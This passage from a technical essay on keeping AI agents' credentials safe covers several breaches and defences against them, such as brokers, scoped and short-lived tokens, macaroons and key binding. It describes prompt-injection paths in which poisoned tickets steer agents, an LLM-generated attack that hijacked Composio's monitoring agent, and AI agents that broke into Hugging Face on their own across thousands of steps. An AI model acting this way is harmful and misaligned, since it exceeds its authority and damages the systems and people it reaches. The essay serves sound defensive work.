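Salesloft initially underestimated the reach of the breach, saying that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues reported that on August 9 the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts (Google's email and documents for businesses). They now advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. It would have been better to assume this from the start, because an attacker who can read one kind of token in a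 store can often read the others.

The email grants limited the damage within each company, since the attacker could read only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, which ended the access those tokens gave. Each customer still had to find and replace any keys in the data already exported.

The second incident reached Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, through a small supplier, Context.ai. In June 2025, Context.ai had released a consumer product whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Its statement, *Security Update* (2026), says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee grant these permissions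 on their own.

Trend Micro traces the attack to password-stealing malware that infected Context.ai in about February 2026. In its account of the attack, no poisoned instruction was involved. Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment in March, shut the environment down and informed one affected customer. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens, which shutting down the environment would not by itself have revoked.

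According to Vercel's (2026) security bulletin, the attacker used the access from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there got into the employee's Vercel account and then an internal environment. There the attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, which often include keys for databases and other services.

Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, after which nobody can read its value back. The variables it reported as stolen lacked this mark. The attacker's access to a customer's key could therefore have depended on one setting, which the customer may have left unchanged without much thought. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults. It also warned customers that deleting a project would not make them safe, because a stolen key may still give access to a production system elsewhere.

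The third incident, at Composio, which runs a connector store for AI agents, is more closely related to poisoned instructions. Composio (2026) says that on May 21 an attacker tried many attacks generated with a language model until one gave them a foothold in an internal agentic tool. The tool monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported failed connectors. The attacker used it to get access to the systems that repair connectors automatically, registered malicious tool definitions, and finally ran code in the environment where Composio executes customers' tool calls.

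The attacker may have misled the agentic tool with poisoned instructions, but Composio does not say so, and the foothold could have come from an ordinary software flaw. The account shows why a monitoring agent can be a valuable foothold. Its job may be only to read and report, but here its reports fed into systems that could make changes.

Composio listed just over 5,000 leaked connections, nearly all of them to GitHub. It says these were about 0.3 per cent of its active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. The attacker probably also had access to a cache containing 5,241 of its customers' API keys. One of the leaked GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave read access to its production code. The damage could have been much greater, given how many tokens the store held.

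Some of the people affected had no direct relationship with Composio. According to Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026), Hyperagent used Composio to connect its service to outside data, and the breach affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of its customers. Hyperagent says its own systems were not affected, but the attacker could still reach these customers' tokens because Composio stored them.

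Composio also found that the attacker had obtained some employees' Gmail tokens and used them to log in to other internal systems. Those systems accepted emailed login links (magic links), so anyone who could read an employee's mailbox could log in as that employee. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, a vendor's commentary, treats the Vercel and Composio incidents as the same attack, both starting with a stolen OAuth token. That fits the path into Vercel reasonably well, but Composio says its own incident started with the agentic tool and does not say exactly where in the sequence the Gmail tokens came in.

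### Agents that find the path themselves

Finding such a path normally takes an attacker skill and patience. In July 2026, AI agents did this work in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes the intrusion to agents that OpenAI was running.

AI agents attacked Hugging Face using a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in ordinary software, and no poisoned instruction caused the intrusion. In Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one flaw let the agents read the secrets and tokens of a program that processes datasets, and a second let them run code there. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they then took control of the underlying machine, collected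 credentials for its cloud services and computing clusters, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They abandoned dead ends and returned to earlier leads until enough of the successful steps connected. A capable human team could in theory have used many of the same weaknesses, but would have found it much harder to try so many routes.

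This makes the reach a more realistic measure of danger. If an attacker can have agents try thousands of steps, a company can rely less on a path through six obscure systems being too tedious to find. The intrusion does not show that a poisoned ticket could make a support agent search for credentials this way, and most support agents have far fewer tools. But a capable agent with permission to run commands might need only a goal, rather than instructions for each step.

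The Hacker News also cites research on companies' AI agents by Token Security, which sells tools for managing them. It found that 51 per cent of the external actions taken by agentic chatbots used credentials written directly into their configuration, and that 65 per cent of those agents had never been used since they were created. The sample may not be typical. But if the figures are even roughly right, many companies could reduce an attacker's reach without losing anything they use, by deleting unused agents and revoking their credentials, which removes every path through them.

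### Edges that recur

The same few kinds of edge appear across these incidents:

| Edge | How control passes | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stores | Systems with different levels of trust use one store, or one store holds many parties' secrets | Cline's cache; the token stores at Drift and Composio |
| Reused identities | One account or credential serves both a risky purpose and a valuable one | Cline's publishing tokens; the Vercel employee's work account |
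| Secrets readable by secrets | A credential opens a place that contains more credentials | Keys in Salesforce data; Vercel's environment variables; login links in Composio employees' email |
| Write access to what others run | An attacker changes code or tools that a more powerful system will execute | Components in Cline's cache; Composio's tool definitions |
| Failed revocation | A copied credential still works after its owner believes it has been cancelled | Cline's npm token |

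Few of these connections would stand out in a list of permissions. The Cline triage job had no permission over the nightly job, and no administrator had granted Drift's attacker access to anyone's AWS account. To find shared stores, a company has to list what each agent and job can write to, then check which other programs read from those places. The stores may include caches, log files and drafts, which people rarely think of as ways for programs to communicate.

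At the shop, the support agent writes draft replies. If an employee reads each draft before sending it, a poisoned draft can at worst mislead the employee. But if another agent uses the drafts to decide on refunds and holds a token for the billing system, the drafts give an attacker a path to that system. The second agent's designers may have trusted the drafts because they came from inside the company, even though a stranger's ticket can shape every sentence in them.

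Reused identities are hard to remove because they are convenient. Cline would have had to maintain separate publishers and package names to keep its test versions apart, and its users would have had to find the right one. Employees also prefer one work account to several. A reasonable compromise is to separate the credentials whose misuse would be hard to undo, such as those that publish software to customers, and accept more sharing elsewhere.

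A company can search the data that each credential gives access to for other passwords and keys. The Drift attacker searched the exported records this way, and Larsen and colleagues advise the affected companies to run the same kind of search. It will miss some secrets, but it is still worth doing before an attack, when the company has time to remove a key from a customer's notes and replace it.

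An attacker with a weak foothold can take control of a powerful system in one step if the foothold includes write access to something that system runs, so such access deserves particular care. Companies usually guard their source code well with reviews and approvals, but they are less likely to review a cached component or a tool definition, which a program may execute just as readily. For each job that holds valuable credentials, it helps to list everything the job loads at startup and who could have changed it.

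Revocation can fail even when a company acts quickly. Composio could not revoke most of the API keys its customers had stored, because only the service that issued a key can revoke it. It had to ask customers to have their own users revoke the keys, and it contacted more than 50 service providers for help. Google also refused to revoke certain tokens that a company's administrator had approved, even though the tokens still worked. Composio warned that deleting a connection from its own system did not guarantee that the token had stopped working.

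Cline now verifies revocations by checking the credential itself, for example by testing whether the old token still works, instead of relying on a management page. Such a test takes a few minutes and would have shown on February 9 that the npm token was still active, eight days before someone used it.

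## Keeping credentials outside the agent

Replacing a stolen token is slow and easy to get wrong, as Cline found, so the shop would do better to keep its database token where the support agent cannot copy it. The agent needs the results of its lookups, but neither the model nor any command it runs needs access to the token that authorises them. The shop can store the token in a credential broker, which runs separately from the agent and adds the token to each request on its way to the database.

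### A request through a broker

An administrator first sets up a connector, a record that holds the token, the address of the service it belongs to, and the way that service expects to receive it. The agent gets only the connector's name. A lookup then goes like this:

1. The agent outputs a call with the connector's name and a customer number.
2. The harness passes the request to the broker without a token.
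3. The broker compares the request's destination with the address in the connector. If they differ, it withholds the token.
4. If they match, the broker adds the token and sends the request to the database.
5. The broker passes the customer's record back to the agent, without the token.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) describes a broker of this kind, Corvic Security Vault, and the properties it needs. The agent must be unable to observe the secret, so the secret cannot be kept in environment variables, in files the agent can open, or in the request as the agent's own code prepares it. The broker must also keep the secret out of the replies it returns to the agent, because an error message may repeat the part of the request that contains it.

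The broker must also send the secret only to its declared origin, the address in the connector. Without this check, a poisoned ticket could make the agent address a lookup to the attacker's server, and the broker would attach the secret, becoming a confused deputy itself.

The agent must also have no ambient cloud identity. A machine rented from a cloud provider can often get its own credentials from a metadata service at a fixed address inside the provider's network. If the support agent can run commands on such a machine and reach that service, it can get cloud credentials without going through the broker.

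Corvic's platform applies these rules to code that an agent runs. The code receives a list of connector names. The platform's execution rules state that no cloud credentials are available and that each connector's credential goes into the headers of requests to that connector's declared host. GitHub Agentic Workflows also keeps secrets away from the agent, but the GitLost agent could still publish private data without seeing any secrets.

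In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman instead proposes giving the agent a token that expires within seconds or minutes and works only with a cryptographic key belonging to that agent. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it, but malicious code running inside the agent might be able to use the key as well. Hartman would also plant fake credentials beside the real ones. An agent has no reason to touch a fake in its ordinary work, so any attempt to use one would make the broker revoke everything the agent holds. The proposal is an early draft for a standard, and he reports no tests of it.

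### Five stages of exposure

Kenney and colleagues divide the exposure of a credential into five stages. At the shop, they would look like this:

| Stage | What happens at the shop | What a broker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A developer pastes the token into the standing instructions | Nobody needs to paste it |
| Propagation | Copies spread to the context, logs, stored memory and generated code | A token that never enters the context leaves no copies there |
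| Trigger | A poisoned ticket asks for the token or for a harmful lookup | The ticket can still ask for the lookup |
| Execution | The database accepts the request because the token permits it | Nothing, since the broker supplies a token with the same rights |
| Persistence | The attacker keeps using a copy of the token from elsewhere | The agent has no copy to give away |

Kenney and colleagues argue that a broker can eliminate the first two stages by design, but that storing the token safely does not address the last two. They seem to understate the broker's effect on persistence. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't steal a token the agent never had, and their own estimates show a large fall in the danger from replayed tokens.

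### Sixteen probes of one product

On September 27, 2026, the team tested the vault from inside the sandbox where Corvic's agents run their code. They specified the expected result of every probe in advance and ran two experiments, one with only a GitHub connector and one with only a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

The tests included a request that should succeed as well as several that should fail. Without the first, a sandbox could pass just because it had no network connection and so couldn't leak a token.

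The successful request went to GitHub, which recognised the account although the code had prepared the request without an authorization header. The platform must therefore have added the token afterwards. The team found nothing resembling a credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. Three public services that repeat back whatever they receive returned no token. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of authentication while the GitHub connector was attached, so the vault had not sent the GitHub token there. Requests to the metadata services of Amazon and Google timed out after six seconds.

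All 16 probes, which covered seven kinds of control, gave the expected result, but the FRED connector did not work. It was set up to send its key in a header, while FRED requires the key in the web address. FRED rejected the request, and no secret leaked. A correct setup would have to put the key in the web address, and Jones and Hardt advise against putting a token there because servers log web addresses. The team counted the working GitHub connector among the 16 successes as a test of function but scored the FRED failure separately, so anyone quoting the perfect score should also mention that failure.

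Kenney and colleagues all work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they chose the probes themselves. They acknowledge that such a small, hand-picked sample cannot show how often the vault would fail. They did not test redirects, in which an approved service sends the request on to another address, or a declared service that an attacker had taken over. Either might defeat the rule about origins. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts its secrets or separates one customer's from another's. They searched for the patterns of common tokens, so they could have missed an unusual one. It would have been more convincing to plant a fake credential with a unique marker and search for that marker, as Chen and colleagues did with skills.

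None of the probes involved a poisoned instruction. This hardly matters for whether the agent can find the token, since code that cannot find it for the owner cannot find it for an attacker either. It matters much more for the harm a manipulated agent could do through the vault, which the team only estimated. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
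|---|---:|---:|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong address | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the team's judgments, so a fall from 20 to 4 does not mean the risk is five times smaller, but their order is believable. The score for excessive permissions barely moves because a token that can delete records can still delete them when a vault supplies it. The large fall for pasted secrets seems to depend on people no longer pasting them, which a broker cannot guarantee. Kenney and colleagues advise companies to detect and block credentials in chat messages and to offer a one-click way to set up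 a connector instead.

### Jobs that prove what they are

A broker may still store a long-lived token that somebody could steal. In some cases, workload identity removes the need for a stored token. The platform confirms the identity of the program or automated job it is running, and the service that the program or job needs to use then issues a credential that lasts a few minutes.

The package registry npm calls this trusted publishing, which GitHub (2025) made generally available in July 2025. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, the build service gives the job a signed statement of its identity. According to Optimism, a blockchain software developer that uses the system, npm then checks who issued the statement, which job it describes and whether it was meant for npm. If everything matches, npm issues a token for that one package,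 which the job uses to publish and then discards.

Publishing with short-lived tokens leaves no long-lived token in a settings page for someone to steal or forget to revoke. Cline switched to this method after its incident. PyPI, the Python registry, has a similar system. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that an attacker has to use a short-lived token immediately, whereas a long-lived one may be stolen unnoticed and still work much later.

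A project can still lose the benefit of trusted publishing by keeping an old token, because npm accepts ordinary tokens as well unless the maintainer disallows them. Some projects had a reason to keep one. npm allowed only one trusted workflow per package, and a project might publish test versions from another. In September, GitHub announced that it had removed this limit (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). Projects on build services that npm didn't support for trusted publishing also needed tokens. npm added support for one of these services, CircleCI, in April (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI*, 2026).

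npm's documentation also claims that nobody can extract these short-lived credentials. An attack on TanStack, which makes libraries for web developers, contradicts this. According to the vulnerability record in Debian's *CVE-2026-45321*, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on May 11, 2026. The attacker exploited a misconfigured job that handled outsiders' proposed changes, poisoned the build cache, and took the identity token from the memory of the process running a job. npm accepted the releases because they came with TanStack's genuine identity. The publishing workflow itself was unchanged. Removing the stored token doesn't help much if a stranger can still change what a publishing job loads, as one could through Cline's cache.

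An attacker who controls an authorized job can publish anything in the project's name for as long as that control lasts. Restricting each token to one package gave TanStack little protection, since all 42 packages evidently trusted the same repository. The tokens' short lifetime also gave little protection, because the whole attack took six minutes (InfoQ, 2026). It would only have stopped the attacker from keeping a token and using it the next month.

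Requiring human approval gives maintainers a chance to stop such a release. PyPI recommends requiring approval before the publishing job runs. npm can hold a new version in a staging area, and since September 2026 a maintainer can approve it only after a malware scan has finished. The scan may miss a lot of malware, judging by scanners' poor results on Hu and colleagues' malicious tools, but a maintainer would probably notice 84 releases that nobody had planned.

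AI agents can have workload identities too. Hartman's broker would give each agent a certificate tied to the environment it runs in. The certificate shows which program is making a request, but not who wrote the text in the agent's context. After reading a poisoned ticket, the shop's agent would still have a valid certificate identifying it as the support agent.

### The danger of a single store

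The main objection to brokers is that they put many secrets in one place. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* makes this objection to AI gateways, which pass an application's requests to several model providers and hold the keys to those providers. Its example is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that attackers compromised in March 2026.

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Aqua Security, Trivy's maker, said attackers had kept their access after an incomplete replacement of credentials. The altered scanner exposed LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI. On March 24 the attackers used it to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords from the computers that installed them. The attack did not require a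 model to follow a poisoned instruction. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) attributes the compromise to a criminal group and lists the TanStack flaw among the signs of the group's activity.

PyPI counts over 119,000 downloads of the two versions, which matches the total from the security vendor HiddenLayer's figures of 102,293 for one and 16,846 for the other. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI puts the time from upload to quarantine at two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better, because 119,000 in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute and LiteLLM normally has about 1,700. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives an early count of 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, which probably covers only part of the period.

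The number of victims is much less certain, since one automated system may download a package many times. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, obtained about 434,000 files that it believes the attackers captured, and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. The company told The Hacker News that it was counting files and thefts of data, not separate systems. But CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) describes the 434,000 as potentially exposed build pipelines, and warns that exposure does not confirm compromise. Hartman's figure of 500,000 corporate identities is even weaker, because Unit 42 gives 500,000 as the number of infected machines in the whole campaign, and attributes it to outside sources such as the malware collectors vx-underground. At least one company, Mercor, has confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it.

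Hartman says the attack succeeded because LiteLLM concentrated long-lived credentials, but I doubt this. The malicious code took whatever it found on any computer with the package, including computers where LiteLLM was installed only as a component of an agent framework and not used as a gateway. LiteLLM says its official gateway image was unaffected because the image used fixed versions of its components. The attack seems to have depended mainly on a stolen publishing token and on users automatically installing the newest version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version automatically.

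A flaw that LiteLLM disclosed the following month supports the objection better, because attackers used it to target the credential store itself. When the gateway checked a caller's key, it placed the key directly into the text of a database query, which allowed SQL injection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) says that an attacker with no login could read the gateway's database and might gain access to the credentials it managed. LiteLLM's notice, also titled *Security Update*, says a researcher had reported the flaw through the company's bug bounty program. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that, according to the security company Sysdig, attackers were using the flaw within days to read sensitive tables.

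### Making the store harder to rob

Without a broker, the same secrets would be scattered across standing instructions, project files and chat transcripts. Kenney and colleagues cite GitGuardian's count of about 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2024. Some of these may never have worked, but the count suggests that people protect scattered secrets poorly. A single store is easier for a company to protect and monitor, but it helps only if the company does so.

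The most basic protection is to isolate the broker from the agent. The broker should run on a separate machine, with few components at fixed versions, and it should not run skills or take instructions from tickets. Hartman would also split the broker into two parts. One decides whether to approve a request and holds no credentials. The other issues credentials and acts only on signed approvals from the first.

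Hartman argues that breaking into the deciding part yields no credentials, and that breaking into the issuing part gives no power to approve requests. Both claims are true, but an attacker who controls the deciding part can sign approvals until the issuing part issues the credentials they want, and an attacker who controls the issuing part doesn't need approvals. The split is still useful because the deciding part has to interpret complicated requests from agents, which probably makes it easier to attack, and it would hold no long-lived secrets to copy.

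A broker that serves many companies can encrypt each company's secrets with a different key, so that someone who steals one key can read only one company's secrets. Separate keys help less against an attacker who runs code inside a broker that can use all of them, so ideally each company would also have its own broker process. Composio's store held roughly 1.7 million active connections, and at that scale these separations could greatly reduce the damage from a breach.

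A hardware security module can sign a request with a private key without revealing the key to any software, including the broker's. An attacker who took over the broker could request signatures, but only until the company removed the attacker. This method works only with services that accept signatures. It cannot protect an ordinary API key or bearer token, because the broker has to send the secret itself with every request.

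### Permitted but harmful requests

All these measures make the credential harder to obtain, but they do not narrow what it permits. Hartman describes an agent that reads performance data from a cloud account, queries a database, opens tickets and messages the staff on call. He argues that an attacker who hijacks the agent while it holds a one-minute token for the performance data cannot reach the other services, because their tokens do not exist yet. But the agent is allowed to request those tokens, and a poisoned instruction can make it do so. The broker compares requests with the agent's usual behaviour, but a database query would probably look normal from an agent that queries the database every day.

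The check on destinations has a similar weakness. GitHub serves public and private repositories from the same address, so a broker could attach the owner's token to a request that publishes private code and still comply with its rule about destinations. The shop's broker would add the token if a poisoned ticket made the support agent look up another customer, because the request would still go to the customer database.

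## Tokens limited in scope, audience and lifetime

A broker will add the database token to a harmful lookup if the token permits that lookup, so the shop also needs a token that permits less. The shop can limit which operations the token allows (its scope), which service accepts it (its audience), which program can present it and how long it works. It can also revoke the token early. Most of these measures hinder a thief who has copied the token, but only a narrow scope does much against a poisoned ticket that gets the agent to misuse the token without copying it.

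### What a narrow scope removes

Limiting a token's scope restricts the data and operations it can be used to reach. If a support agent's token permits reading orders but not issuing refunds, an attacker cannot use it to get a refund, whether they steal the token or only manipulate the agent.

An intrusion in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, shows how much damage an identity's assigned permissions can allow. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who controlled two service principals, the identities that applications use in Azure. The attacker used one of them to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations within 35 minutes. The main run lasted about seven minutes and included over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of which succeeded. The identity's roles allowed all this. Locks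 on some resources blocked a few operations, and attempts to delete databases failed only because the attacker used an unsupported version of an interface. These identities belonged to ordinary applications, not AI agents, but an agent's identity with the same roles would have allowed the same operations.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification includes a procedure for keeping scopes small. When a client sends a request without a token, the server should name the scopes that the operation needs, and the client should request only those. If the server names none, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. That list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but a careless server developer can include more, which leads clients to request more access than they need.

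An agent that later needs more permissions can get them through step-up authorization. The server refuses the operation and identifies the missing scope, and the client requests a new token that covers this scope and all those it requested before, so that the agent doesn't lose a permission it still needs. The drawback is that the agent's permissions only grow. Suppose the support agent can read orders at the start of the morning, gains the right to change addresses at ten o'clock, and can issue refunds from eleven. A poisoned ticket that arrives at noon can make the agent use all three permissions, even if a legitimate reply would need only the first. The shop would do better to start each ticket with a new, narrow token.

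### Audience and forwarded tokens

Limiting a token's audience to one service keeps an attacker from using it to get into others. The shop's customer database and billing system may trust the same authorization server. If neither checks a token's audience, a token stolen from one may also give access to the other.

An OAuth standard, Resource Indicators (RFC 8707), lets the client name the intended service when it asks for a token. The authorization server can then write that service into the token, and other services can reject it. This protection requires action by the client, the authorization server and the service receiving the token. MCP requires clients to name the service whether or not the authorization server supports this, and requires MCP servers to check that each token was meant for them. However, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes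 that naming the service binds a token only if the authorization server supports it. WorkOS says that developers still widely omit both measures, although naming the service has been compulsory since June 2025. WorkOS sells login software and gives no figures, but the omission is easy to understand because everything appears to work without the check.

The check matters most when one service calls another. Suppose the MCP server in front of the customer database has to ask the billing system whether a customer has already had a refund. The easy solution is to forward the token it received from the agent. Several things then go wrong:

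- The billing system has to accept a token meant for the database, so its audience check must go.
- Anyone who controls the billing system, or can read its logs, gets a token that also works at the database.
- The billing log lists the employee and the agent but not the server that made the call.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who finds a forwarded token in a log or crash file and uses it to make a new transaction for a larger amount. MCP therefore forbids a server from passing on the token it received. To call another service, the server must obtain a separate token from that service's authorization server.

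A separate token for the second call isn't necessarily safer. If the database's MCP server holds a service account with access to every invoice, it can become a confused deputy, using that access on behalf of someone who doesn't have it. The token needs to reflect the employee and the task that the call serves.

### A token for one customer's record

Token exchange (RFC 8693), the standard by Jones and colleagues, is a way to get such a token. Suppose customer 4127 logs in to the support form at 10:00 and submits a ticket about a late parcel. An employee assigns the ticket to the agent, and the exchange goes like this:

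1. The harness sends the authorization server one token that identifies the employee and another that identifies the agent. It names the customer database and asks to read the record of customer 4127.
2. The authorization server checks that the employee may read the record and that the agent may act for her.
3. It issues a new token for this one lookup.
4. The harness, or a broker, presents the new token to the database.

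The new token contains the following:

| Part of the token | Value | Use at the database |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The employee | Confirms whose authority the request relies on |
| Actor | The support agent | Allows stricter rules for agents and puts both names in the log |
| Audience | The customer database | Makes the token useless at other services |
| Permitted operation | Read the record of customer 4127 | Excludes other records and all changes |
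| Expiry | 10:10 | Ends the access after ten minutes |

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "read customers", which is too coarse to limit access to a single record. The Rich Authorization Requests extension (RFC 9396) describes the permitted operation in a structured form. The database has to interpret and enforce that description.

If the ticket contains an instruction to look up customer 5000, the database now rejects the query. This works only if the harness takes the number 4127 from the login session, as in Quarkslab's repair. If the model chose the number, the authorization server would issue a valid token for customer 5000.

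The employee's original token also remains valid after the exchange. An attacker who steals both that token and the agent's token can repeat the exchange for other records, so both tokens should stay with the harness or the broker.

Authority should shrink again when the database's server calls the billing system:

| Who presents the token | Who accepts it | What it permits | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
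| Harness, for the employee | Authorization server | Requests for tokens within her job | End of her shift |
| Support agent | Customer database | Reading the record of customer 4127 | 10:10 |
| Database's MCP server | Billing system | Reading the refund status of one order | 10:02 |

The last token's permissions are not a subset of the previous token's, since the agent's database token gave no access to billing. According to notes from a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, a participant similarly said that authority does not always narrow when a request crosses into another organisation's systems. The shop can instead limit each token to permissions that the employee herself has and that this step of her task requires. The token exchange standard does not enforce that rule, so the shop has to configure the authorization server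 to apply it.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend a transaction token for calls between the small programs that make up one service. The token contains the details of one transaction, such as the amount of a refund, and a service should reject the token if anyone changes those details. A thief who copied the token for a 20-dollar refund could not use it to pay out 200 dollars.

Existing tokens are worse at describing long chains of agents. Token exchange can list earlier actors inside the entry for the current one, but a service is allowed to base its decision only on the subject and the current actor. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that George Fletcher, who had reviewed the recent proposals, argued at a June meeting that agents need a more capable mechanism. Another proposal, presented in July, concerns agents that start smaller agents to help them. These helpers often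 use the first agent's credential, so a service cannot tell them apart, and no one can issue a narrow token to just one of them.

### Restrictions that a holder can add

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every hop. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues proposed in 2014, are tokens that any holder can restrict further without that call.

The construction uses HMAC, a function that computes a short signature from a key and a text. Nobody can feasibly produce the signature without the key, or work back from the signature to the key. The database has a secret key K and gives each macaroon an identifier n. The first signature is

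s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

To add a restriction r₁, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one. In general,

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest signature. The database knows K, so it can recompute the chain, compare the result with that signature and check that the request meets every restriction. Someone who receives a macaroon with two restrictions can use s₂ to add a third, but they cannot remove the second because they never received s₁.

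At the shop, the harness could start the day with a macaroon for reading any customer's record. When the ticket arrives, the harness adds "customer 4127 only" and "before 10:10" and uses the restricted macaroon for the agent's lookups. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, the harness can add "delivery dates only". It can do all of this without contacting the issuer.

This is quick and takes few resources, but the issuer has no record of the narrowing and no chance to refuse it. The broad macaroon also remains valid, so the harness must guard it as carefully as the employee's original token. An ordinary macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it within its restrictions. The service must recognise each restriction, too. The shop could arrange that for its own database, but it can't make an outside payment company accept macaroons, and that company may well support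 OAuth already.

### Binding a token to a key

Even a narrow token usually works for anyone who copies it. Key binding stops an attacker from using a copied token on another machine without the client's private key. OAuth's Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP, RFC 9449) does this with a pair of cryptographic keys. The client keeps the private key and sends the public one with its token request, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request to the database, the client signs a proof that contains the address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The database checks that the proof was signed with the key identified in the token. An attacker who finds only the token in a log cannot sign a new proof because they don't have the private key.

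The binding protects a token only if the private key is itself protected. A malicious skill that can read a token file can also read a key file in the next folder. Kasselman and colleagues suggest storing keys in dedicated hardware where it is available. As with a broker's keys, this prevents an attacker from copying the key but not from misusing it. An attacker who steers the agent through a poisoned ticket doesn't need the key, because the harness will sign a request to look up a stranger's record as it would any other request.

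Key binding is also less common than the standard's age might suggest. The core MCP specification still has clients present bearer tokens, and many MCP servers do not use OAuth at all. IAMDevBox (2026), a website about identity software, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53 per cent relied on static API keys and 8.5 per cent used OAuth. These second-hand figures describe published code and are weak evidence of which servers people use most. An ordinary API key is not limited to an audience or bound to a key holder, and often has no expiry date, so a server that accepts one gets none of these protections. Kasselman and colleagues consider static keys unsuitable as an identity for agents.

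### What a shorter lifetime achieves

A short lifetime removes the edge from a copied token to later use. How much it helps depends on how quickly the thief acts. Suppose a token lives for T minutes, an attacker steals it at a random moment in that time, and they first try it d minutes later. If d is less than T, the probability that it still works is

p = (T − d) / T

and otherwise it is zero. For two lifetimes this gives:

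| Delay before first use | Token that lives one hour | Token that lives ten minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 seconds | 99% | 95% |
| 5 minutes | 92% | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 87% | 20% |

A shorter lifetime also leaves the attacker less time to use a token that still works. The average usable time across all thefts, including those in which the token expires before the attacker can use it, is (T − d)² / 2T. With a delay of eight minutes, that is about 22.5 minutes for the hour-long token and 12 seconds for the ten-minute one.

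Attackers can use stolen credentials within minutes. In the 27 confirmed cases of password-stealing malware that the security company Elastic examined for its 2026 report, attackers logged in on average eight minutes after infection, according to DQ Channels. The cloud vault theft with a secret from GitHub, which Microsoft disclosed on November 5, 2026, took the attacking agent five minutes. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this was one observed case, not an average. A batch of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, but the agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*.

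Neither source measures theft from AI agents. The malware collected people's passwords, and the agent on GitHub found an application's secret. These cases show how quickly attackers act, but not how often a ten-minute token would have stopped them.

The 20 per cent in the table is probably too favourable to the shop, because an average of eight minutes can include some very fast attacks. If half the attackers took two minutes and half took fourteen, the average would still be eight, but a stolen ten-minute token would be valid when used in 40 per cent of cases. The assumption that tokens are stolen at a random moment in their lifetime is also doubtful. If the harness requests a token when a ticket arrives, a run that reads a poisoned ticket will start with a fresh token. A token stolen one minute after its issue has nine minutes left, which is longer than the eight-minute delay. The attacker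 could also set up a server that uses each token as soon as it arrives.

Some attacks take very little time even after that. The main run of deletions in Azure would have finished before a single ten-minute token expired.

### Refresh tokens

A ten-minute access token offers little protection if the thief can get another. In the Azure case, Microsoft observed five tokens issued to the identity that carried out the deletions, and the attacker used four of them for the deletions. A thief with an agent's refresh token could likewise use it to get new access tokens.

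The authorization server can bind the refresh token to a key, as with DPoP, or it can rotate refresh tokens. With rotation, each refresh token works only once, and the server returns a new one with every new access token. Model Context Protocol requires rotation for public clients, which are programs such as desktop applications that cannot store a secret securely.

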